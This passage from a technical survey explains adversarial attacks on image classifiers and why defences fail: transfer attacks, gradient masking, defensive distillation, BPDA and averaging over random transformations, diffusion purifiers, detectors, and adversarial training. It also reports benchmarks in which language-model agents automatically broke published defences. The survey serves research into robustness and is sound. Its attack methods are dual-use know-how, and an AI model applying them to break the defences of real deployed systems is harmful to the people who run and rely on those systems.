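Mądry and colleagues found that a separately trained copy with the same defence was a much better source of attacks on their network than an undefended copy. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They assembled two versions of each of 36 architectures, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it. The architectures included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. From these 72 models, they chose eight small ones as sources of attacks and sixteen larger ones as targets.

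They generated adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images. The attack averages gradients over copies of each image at different brightness levels, which helps the examples transfer, and it made no queries to the targets. Each figure below is the targets' average accuracy over 32 pairs of models, so a lower number means better transfer.

| Source of the examples | Targets with adversarial training | Targets with standard training |
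|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard training | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained targets averaged 48.09% accuracy on adversarial examples from standard models, but only 13.16% on examples from other adversarially trained models. The pattern held when the source and target had different architectures. These averages include images that a target gets wrong without any attack, so comparing sources for the same kind of target is safer than comparing kinds of target. Switching from a standard to an adversarially trained source lowers accuracy by about six percentage points for standard targets and about 35 for adversarially trained ones.

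Awad and colleagues conclude that each model trained this way gives attackers a better tool against the others. However, they allowed changes of up to 16/255 to every pixel, twice the usual limit, and counted any wrong answer as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that this common test can exaggerate transfer, because a large enough change may damage the picture's content and lower every model's accuracy even if the models share no particular weakness.

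Wang and colleagues therefore made 4/255 their main budget and counted only images that every system compared had classified correctly before the attack. They also ran targeted attacks at 16/255, where general damage to the picture is unlikely to produce the chosen label. They deliberately used a simple attack, essentially PGD on a single source model, so that any transfer would come from the defences and not from a sophisticated method. Attacks transferred among adversarially trained classifiers and, weakly, between defended and undefended models with the same architecture. This weak transfer fits the high accuracy that Awad and colleagues measured for adversarially trained models against attacks generated on standard ones.

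Purification defences process an image to remove an attacker's changes before a classifier sees it. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, and others use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then reconstructs a clean picture. Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples against one diffusion purifier and tried them on the others. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at a perturbation budget of 4/255, without querying the target. Keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between purifiers at random, would therefore offer little protection against this attack.

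That conclusion is limited because the source and target systems used different purifiers but the same classifier, which in effect gave the attacker the target's classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier does not produce transfer by itself, because examples built against weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. This supports their claim that the purifiers share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the attack would work equally well against a service with an unknown classifier. At 4/255, most attacks also almost never produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen. Wang and colleagues tested transfer only within each family of defences, so they did not test whether examples made against adversarially trained models fool purifiers, or the reverse.

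### Less skill

Query and transfer attacks reduce what an attacker must know about the target, but a person still has to fit the attack to the defence. This has always taken less ingenuity for image classifiers than for ordinary software. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most of the best attacks on computer systems come from human ingenuity, whereas simple algorithms that need little computation, such as PGD, break defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than anyone could by hand. The person's remaining work is to get the defence's code to run and find a gradient that is useful for attacking it.

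*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that work language-model agents can do. In the final version, published in July 2025, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defences, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. The gap between the two Claude models was much smaller on a set of defences that researchers had rewritten as tidy teaching exercises, where Opus 4 broke 79% and Sonnet 3.5 broke 75%. The ensemble broke 87% of that set.

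A preprint from March 2025 by Carlini, Rando and colleagues describes the test. They searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with distinct defences and public code. Only 46 of these ran after a few hours of effort, mostly because the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Some papers had several defences or implementations, so the 46 papers gave 51 real-world targets. A Google self-study course supplied another 24. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

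Carlini and colleagues also examined where agents got stuck. They divided the task into four stages and counted how many of the 51 defences the best agent on real-world code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took through each stage.

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that gradients exist | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

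Most of the failures came before the attack itself began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacked. The agents also never found a remedy for defences whose gradients pointed in useless directions. Attacking a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per attempt, depending on the model, so even a low success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker with many targets.

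Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the agents may have seen those attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not settle whether a defence works, because they may have run the defence with poor settings.

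These scores are for agents from the first half of 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents discovered algorithms that outperform more than 30 published ones at attacking language models.

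## Defences that hide gradients, clean inputs or detect attacks

A gradient-based attack fails when no permitted change to the input causes an error, but it can also fail when such changes exist and the gradient doesn't help the attacker find them. Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors.

### The same errors without a slope

Consider a classifier that takes a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 and answers "airplane" or "cat". The correct answer is "airplane" for every $x$ below 0.6, but the classifier has learned to switch at 0.5. It gives "cat" the probability

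$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}}.$$

At $x = 0.45$ this probability is 0.27 and its slope is about 3.9. An attacker who may change $x$ by 0.1 follows the slope upwards to 0.55, where the probability of "cat" is 0.73 and the answer is wrong.

Now suppose the designer makes the classifier return only its answer, coded as 0 for "airplane" and 1 for "cat". The output is a step function whose slope is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined. Because the slope at 0.45 is zero, FGSM leaves $x$ there. Accuracy under FGSM on this input rises from 0% to 100%, but the classifier still answers "cat" for every $x$ between 0.5 and 0.6.

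PGD from a random starting point would land in the faulty region a quarter of the time, because there is only one number to change. In an image with thousands of pixels, random changes rarely produce the errors that following a gradient would. The attacker can instead follow the slope of the smooth function $p(x)$, or of any similar substitute, and submit the resulting input to the step-shaped version.

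Masking need not be deliberate. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, one-step adversarial training and defensive distillation both flattened the model by accident.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it with two networks of the same size, in the hope of making the second less sensitive to small changes. Their method adds a setting, the temperature $T$, to the softmax:

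$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z_l(x)/T}}.$$

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The designer trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. For a badly written 7, the network might assign 60% to "7" and 40% to "1". A second network learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. Papernot and colleagues expected that this would stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely. The designer sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

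The defence looked very effective when Papernot and colleagues tested it with a targeted attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values. With a training temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and even more sharply on MNIST. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother.

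Their argument rests on the slope of the softmax output:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l \frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every slope smaller. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, although they acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis. But training changes the logits, and a network that divides them by 100 before the softmax can learn logits 100 times larger and be just as confident. This explains the enlarged logits that Carlini and Wagner found.

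Suppose the two highest logits differ by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. At a temperature of 100, the distilled network makes the second class $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, as probable as the first, just as the ordinary network does at a temperature of 1. When the designer resets the distilled network's temperature to 1, the ratio becomes $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient then rounds to zero as well. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so resetting the temperature doesn't change the label of any input and therefore corrects no errors.

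In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. This second test added little evidence, because both attacks used gradients that had passed through the same softmax. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published the same month, Carlini and Wagner shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other small changes to the original attack. The modified attack made the network assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

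Papernot and colleagues found that raising the distillation temperature made attacks fail more often, but Carlini and Wagner, using a later, stronger attack, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network. Adversarial examples built with a large enough confidence margin $\kappa$ on an undefended MNIST network also fooled the distilled network every time.

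Two results fit this account less well. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why. Distillation increased the average Euclidean change their attack needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have made the networks slightly more robust, or the attack may have been slightly worse at finding small changes.

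### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their papers claimed that the defences resisted white-box attackers, but none gave a proof. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the threat model in each paper.

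They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step-like operation or numerically unstable arithmetic. Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence is randomised. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds an image through a network many times in succession. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes, so a slope of 0.5 at each of 100 passes gives about $10^{-30}$ and a slope of 2 gives about $10^{30}$.

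Thermometer encoding is a defence that shatters gradients, but an attacker can replace them with an approximation. The defence converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope there is zero. Raising it to 0.71 crosses a step, and the next zero becomes a one. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the original defence to compute the output, but replaces each step with a ramp to compute the gradient. The ramp's slope shows which way to change the pixel, and over many iterations the changes add up until they cross a step.

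The simplest form of BPDA suits a defence that processes the image with a function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. Such a function usually returns something close to its input, so the attacker treats its slope as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the image with $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. The attacker should approximate $g$ only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation to compute the output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, presumably because it was then searching for the errors of a different model.

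Randomised defences call for averaging. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, a gradient from one draw mixes the direction that works in general with an accident of that draw. Expectation over transformation averages the gradients of $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

Averaging the gradient over $k$ random draws keeps the part common to all draws, while the random part typically shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Ten draws were enough to break stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step.

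Another defence randomly resized each image and added randomly positioned padding around it. Its designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled from the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten random runs.

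When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over a different variable. If $g$ repeatedly adjusts an image until the image belongs to a set of acceptable images, the attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that $g$ leaves unchanged. The attacker can then compute the gradient with respect to $z$ without going through the repeated adjustments.

The table gives the remaining accuracy of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, each without added adversarial training. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

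| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Step-like code | 0% |
| Image transformations such as compression and patch replacement | Steps, some with randomness | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | Classed as a shattered gradient | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 0% |
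| PixelDefend | Long chain of computations | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long chain of computations | 55% |

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The other kept 15% at about half that limit.

Gradient masking can also undermine a defence that works on its own. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The step-like encoding had weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the network never learned to resist stronger ones. The original results already showed a sign of the problem, because examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%,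 lower than the white-box attack did.

### Cleaning the input

A purifier processes an image before it reaches the classifier, and can be used with a classifier that has had no special training. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences, is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues got around both obstacles with BPDA and measured 9% accuracy. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

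Defense-GAN purifies an input by replacing it with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's images of MNIST digits and found some that looked like the original digit but were misclassified. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged, so the principle behind the defence gives no protection against it, but the actual purifier often altered these images enough to undo the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving Defense-GAN with the 55% accuracy shown in the table. Its remaining robustness came from the purifier's inaccuracies, which a designer would normally try to remove.

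Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which add random noise and then reconstruct the image in many small steps. The noise is supposed to drown out the attacker's changes, but it does so less well than the size of each change suggests. In the earlier worked example of a linear classifier, changes of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image shifted the score by 4.8. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is eight times larger at each pixel, yet it typically shifts the same score by only

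$$0.25 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.7,$$

because its contributions mostly cancel. For this classifier, the attacker's combined effect would still stand out clearly from the noise, so the purifier depends on the reconstruction to remove it.

The reconstruction is difficult to attack with gradients. The simplest way to obtain a gradient is to store the intermediate results of every step, and Wang and colleagues list nine of eleven diffusion purifiers as prone to running out of memory. They also report that the simple form of BPDA, which treats the purifier's slope as 1, is ineffective against diffusion purifiers. A likely reason is that a diffusion purifier redraws much of the image, so its output does not closely follow small changes in its input.

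Attackers have found other substitutes. DiffPGD, from 2023, takes its gradients from DDIM, a diffusion procedure that is easier to differentiate. It does not average over random draws, so it is less effective against purifiers that use random noise. Later attacks added averaging. Wang and colleagues' attack combines it with PGD and DDIM. At 4/255, its 80.4% success rate left the purifiers with only 19.6% accuracy on images they had classified correctly before the attack.

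The average covers eight target purifiers: five that use diffusion and three that use simpler methods such as blurring and compression. If each counts equally, the attack must have succeeded at least 69% of the time on average against the diffusion purifiers, even if it always succeeded against the others. Robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful permitted change exists, not on how the attacker found it, so the shared classifier does not weaken the result as a measure of robust accuracy. An attack fitted to each purifier could only lower the measured robust accuracy further.

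### The MeanSparse case

Gradient masking can still affect the top of a current ranking. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by robust accuracy. It reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, where someone has found a stronger attack, the lower figure. The second-placed model on its CIFAR-10 table uses MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse takes values inside the network that are close to their average and replaces them with the average. Small changes to those values then don't affect the output, so the slope is zero, as in the step example.

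Without the operator, the network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. With it, accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, an apparent gain of about 1.6 percentage points. When the testers ran Auto-PGD with BPDA to get past the operator, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly lower than without the operator.

The leaderboard contains two similar cases. In one, the designers added MeanSparse to a different network, and in the other, they added a neural ODE block, which processes the network's internal representation of the image by solving a differential equation.

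| Addition to an adversarially trained network | Without the addition | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The attack that showed the neural ODE block did not help reused adversarial examples made for the network without the block. In all three cases, the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack but not under the better attack. These figures do not prove that the additions weakened the networks, because they are all upper bounds on robustness and the testers worked harder to attack the modified networks than the originals.

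Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs no gradient, so it might have exposed the problem. But it searches at random, which is much less efficient than following a good gradient, and networks this robust have few errors that are easy to find. Extra runs can find more errors. Another entry, k-winners-take-all, also disrupts gradients, because it keeps only the largest values in each layer. One further run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered its accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%.

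### Detectors

A detector rejects suspicious inputs instead of trying to label them correctly. Researchers generally assumed detection would be easier than robust classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them.

Against a detector, an attacker must fool the classifier and pass a second test. The Carlini-Wagner attack already minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the change and a penalty $\ell$ that is positive until the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. A detector adds one more term:

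$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\left(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\right).$$

The new penalty $\ell_D$ is positive while the detector flags the input and zero once the detector accepts it. The attacker can use the same search as before, provided $\ell_D$ has a useful gradient.

One detector measured how densely the training images of the predicted class surrounded an input, using the values in the network's last hidden layer. It rejected inputs in sparse regions. Carlini and Wagner wrote the penalty as

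$$\ell_D(x') = \max\left(-\log \text{density}(x') - m,\; 0\right),$$

where $m$ is the median of the negative log-density for the training images. The penalty vanishes when the altered image lies in a region at least as dense as that of a typical training image. On MNIST this increased the average Euclidean change from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing it. On CIFAR-10 the attacker needed no such penalty, because 80% of the adversarial examples lay in denser regions than the original photographs.

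Three other detectors used a trained network to recognise adversarial examples. The table shows how often each one caught an attacker who did not know about it, and the average change that an informed attacker needed. The informed attacks succeeded against all three.

| Detector | Dataset | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
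| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The detector in the last row also raised a false alarm on 28% of clean images. It had caught 99% of adversarial examples made with FGSM and another simple attack, so even an attacker who didn't know about the detector could evade it more often by using a better search. Keeping a detector's weights secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the first detector on separate data, and examples built against the copy fooled the original 98% of the time. The average change to the image was only 4% larger than in the same test without a detector.

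Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One used principal component analysis, which re-expresses each image as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial MNIST digits made unusually heavy use of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in clean MNIST digits and slightly above zero in altered ones. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border pixels unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

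Whether an attack works can depend on the choice of penalty. Another detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected inputs on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples. They had built the penalty from probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant $c$ suited the whole search. They defeated the detector only after choosing a different objective. A designer who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

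Five of the ten detectors did not make the classifier any harder to attack, and three made it only slightly harder. The remaining two helped only on simple datasets.

### From robust detection to robust classification

These attacks don't rule out a better detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. A detector is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. The resulting classifier never rejects and is robust on the same image at distance $\epsilon/2$.

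A classifier can be built from a detector that is robust at 8/255. Its input is an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker has produced by changing an image $x$ by at most 4/255. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier copies the detector's label for it. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches every input within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and copies the detector's label for that input.

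The search always finds something, because the clean image $x$ is within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The classifier may find some other input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{4}{255} + \frac{4}{255} = \frac{8}{255}.$$

The detector is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any input it accepts there. The argument works for any measure of distance. Tramèr compares it to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

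The construction is impractical as a defence because it requires searching all inputs within 4/255 of an image, which is another non-convex problem that nobody can solve exactly for a large network. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient robust detector, even if no efficient robust classifier exists.

Tramèr proposes using it as a plausibility test instead. If a detector has a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, as claimed, then there must be an inefficient classifier with a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. The best known result at 4/255 without external data was about 79%. He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. None of the papers mentioned this implication, and later evaluations completely broke many of the detectors.

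The test is convincing only if a slow but highly robust classifier would also be a breakthrough. Tramèr argues that it would, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and growing evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers. His construction uses no more data than the original detector. If researchers could gain robustness from computation alone, an impressive detector would be less suspicious.

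The halved distance also allows detectors some real advantage over classifiers. Tramèr proves a converse: a robust classifier at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a computationally inefficient detector at $\epsilon$, which rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. The 79% classifier at 4/255 would give a detector with at least 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier on RobustBench from the same 2021 project, also trained without external data, has 64.58% robust accuracy at that distance. But the construction guarantees only 79% accuracy on clean images, so the detector may reject many of them.

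The reduction also extends some proved limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can be robust on a task at some distance, however much computation it uses, no detector can be robust at twice that distance. Tramèr notes that this applies to the conflict he and Boneh had proved between robustness to different kinds of perturbation. It does not apply to results showing only that robust classifiers are hard to compute, because an inefficient classifier would not contradict them.

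## Adversarial training and the perturbations it does not cover

Adversarial training, the method behind the two defences that Athalye and colleagues found free of obfuscated gradients, removes some of a network's errors instead of hiding them from an attacker's search. The resulting robustness therefore usually holds when the attacker changes the search method, though it often fails against a different kind of perturbation.

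### The training loop

On a training set of $n$ images, the defender's task in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses each image's loss under that change.

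PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem. For the CIFAR-10 network, one round of training went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in the perturbation set.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by 2/255 per step and clipping the total change to 8/255.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and the original labels.
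5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then start again with the next batch.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although new weights also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth, because the gradient at an exact maximum then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since PGD finds only approximate maxima and common network components make the loss non-smooth. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

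The method needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small ones against PGD, some gave the same answer to every input, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Network size may also explain why Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gained nothing from training on many-step adversarial examples from ImageNet. They suspected that they needed much larger models.

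Adversarial training also needs a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Researchers have therefore kept trying to make training with one-step attacks work.

### Why one-step training fails

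Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy on such examples was 74.5%, close to its 77.6% on clean images and well above an undefended network's 27.2%. Under a many-step attack with the same budget, its accuracy was 3.0%, barely better than the undefended network's 1.8%.

One cause of misleading results is label leaking. When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 88.7% of the altered images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones, so the attack was helping it. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the score is $w^\top x + b$, the gradient of the loss points along $-y\,w$, and FGSM adds

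$$\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, \text{sign}(w).$$

Every image of class +1 receives the same pattern, and every image of class −1 receives its negative. A network that learns to recognise the pattern can predict the label from it without using the object in the image. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe it remains simple enough to recognise. The effect disappeared when they used either a many-step attack or a one-step attack that did not use the correct label.

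Label leaking can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network with 3.0% accuracy showed none. It had trained on a one-step attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability and never uses the correct label.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that Wong and colleagues had named. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had maximized the loss almost as well as PGD's many steps.

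FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right].$$

A value of 1 means the gradients all point the same way, and a value near 0 means the gradient at the image does not predict the gradients nearby. This measure dropped sharply when the collapse occurred. Training had lowered the loss by curving the loss surface around the images, the loophole that Tramèr and colleagues had described. Even a single filter in a one-layer network can produce this effect.

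These experiments also undermine Wong and colleagues' explanation that a random start helps because it stops the network from training only on the corners of the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran ten-step PGD during training but moved every resulting perturbation to a corner before using it. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners does not cause the failure.

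They argue instead that a random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter, because a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. At a budget of 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 and clipping gives the same average Euclidean length as a plain 7/255 step. If length is what matters, the plain 7/255 step should work as well. It gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start, while a plain 8/255 step gave 36.35%. In all three cases, training was stopped before any collapse. The random start only postpones the problem, since training with it at a budget of 10/255 gave 0% accuracy unless they stopped early.

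Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by regularly measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images, and stop training when it drops. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps gradients aligned within the perturbation set. It prevented the collapse in their tests, including at larger perturbation budgets.

### Why PGD training carries over to other searches

If PGD comes close to finding the worst permitted change, a network with a low loss under PGD will also have a low loss under any other permitted change. Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment suggested that PGD does come close, and AutoAttack's small effect on their CIFAR-10 network is consistent with this. Bartoldson and colleagues report that recent networks of this kind tend to be only about one point more accurate under 40 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss than under AutoAttack. Andriushchenko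 and Flammarion note that researchers have also been able to prove robustness formally for small adversarially trained networks.

None of this protects the network against perturbations outside the set $\mathcal{S}$. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. They reported that it also resisted changes with a Euclidean length of up to 4.5, which it had not been trained on, but they measured this with PGD.

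Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture on the same perturbation set and added attacks that use only the network's answers. Accuracy at a Euclidean length of 2 was just 11.3%. The network's first layer explains the difference. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero, and the layer had learned filters of the form

$$z = \max\left(0,\; \alpha(x - 0.3)\right).$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't raise a black pixel far enough to switch such a filter on, so the filter makes the network robust to these perturbations. But an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5 each, because $\sqrt{16 \times 0.5^2} = 2$, and those pixels pass the threshold. The filter's slope is zero for every value below 0.3, which masks the network's gradients and keeps PGD from finding this attack.

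### A conflict between perturbations

An obvious remedy is to train on every kind of perturbation that matters. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data this can't succeed, using the simple task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

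With 10,000 weak features and $\alpha = 2$, each weak feature has an average of ±0.02 and random variation fifty times as large. A single feature has the same sign as the label 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

The attacker may choose between two perturbation sets. The $\ell_\infty$ set allows a change of $2\eta$ to every feature, here 0.04, and the $\ell_1$ set allows changes that add up to 2. A short argument shows why no classifier can handle both:

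- Start with an input of class +1. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak feature, which moves their average from $+\eta$ to $-\eta$. They now look exactly like the weak features of class −1, while the strong feature is unchanged.
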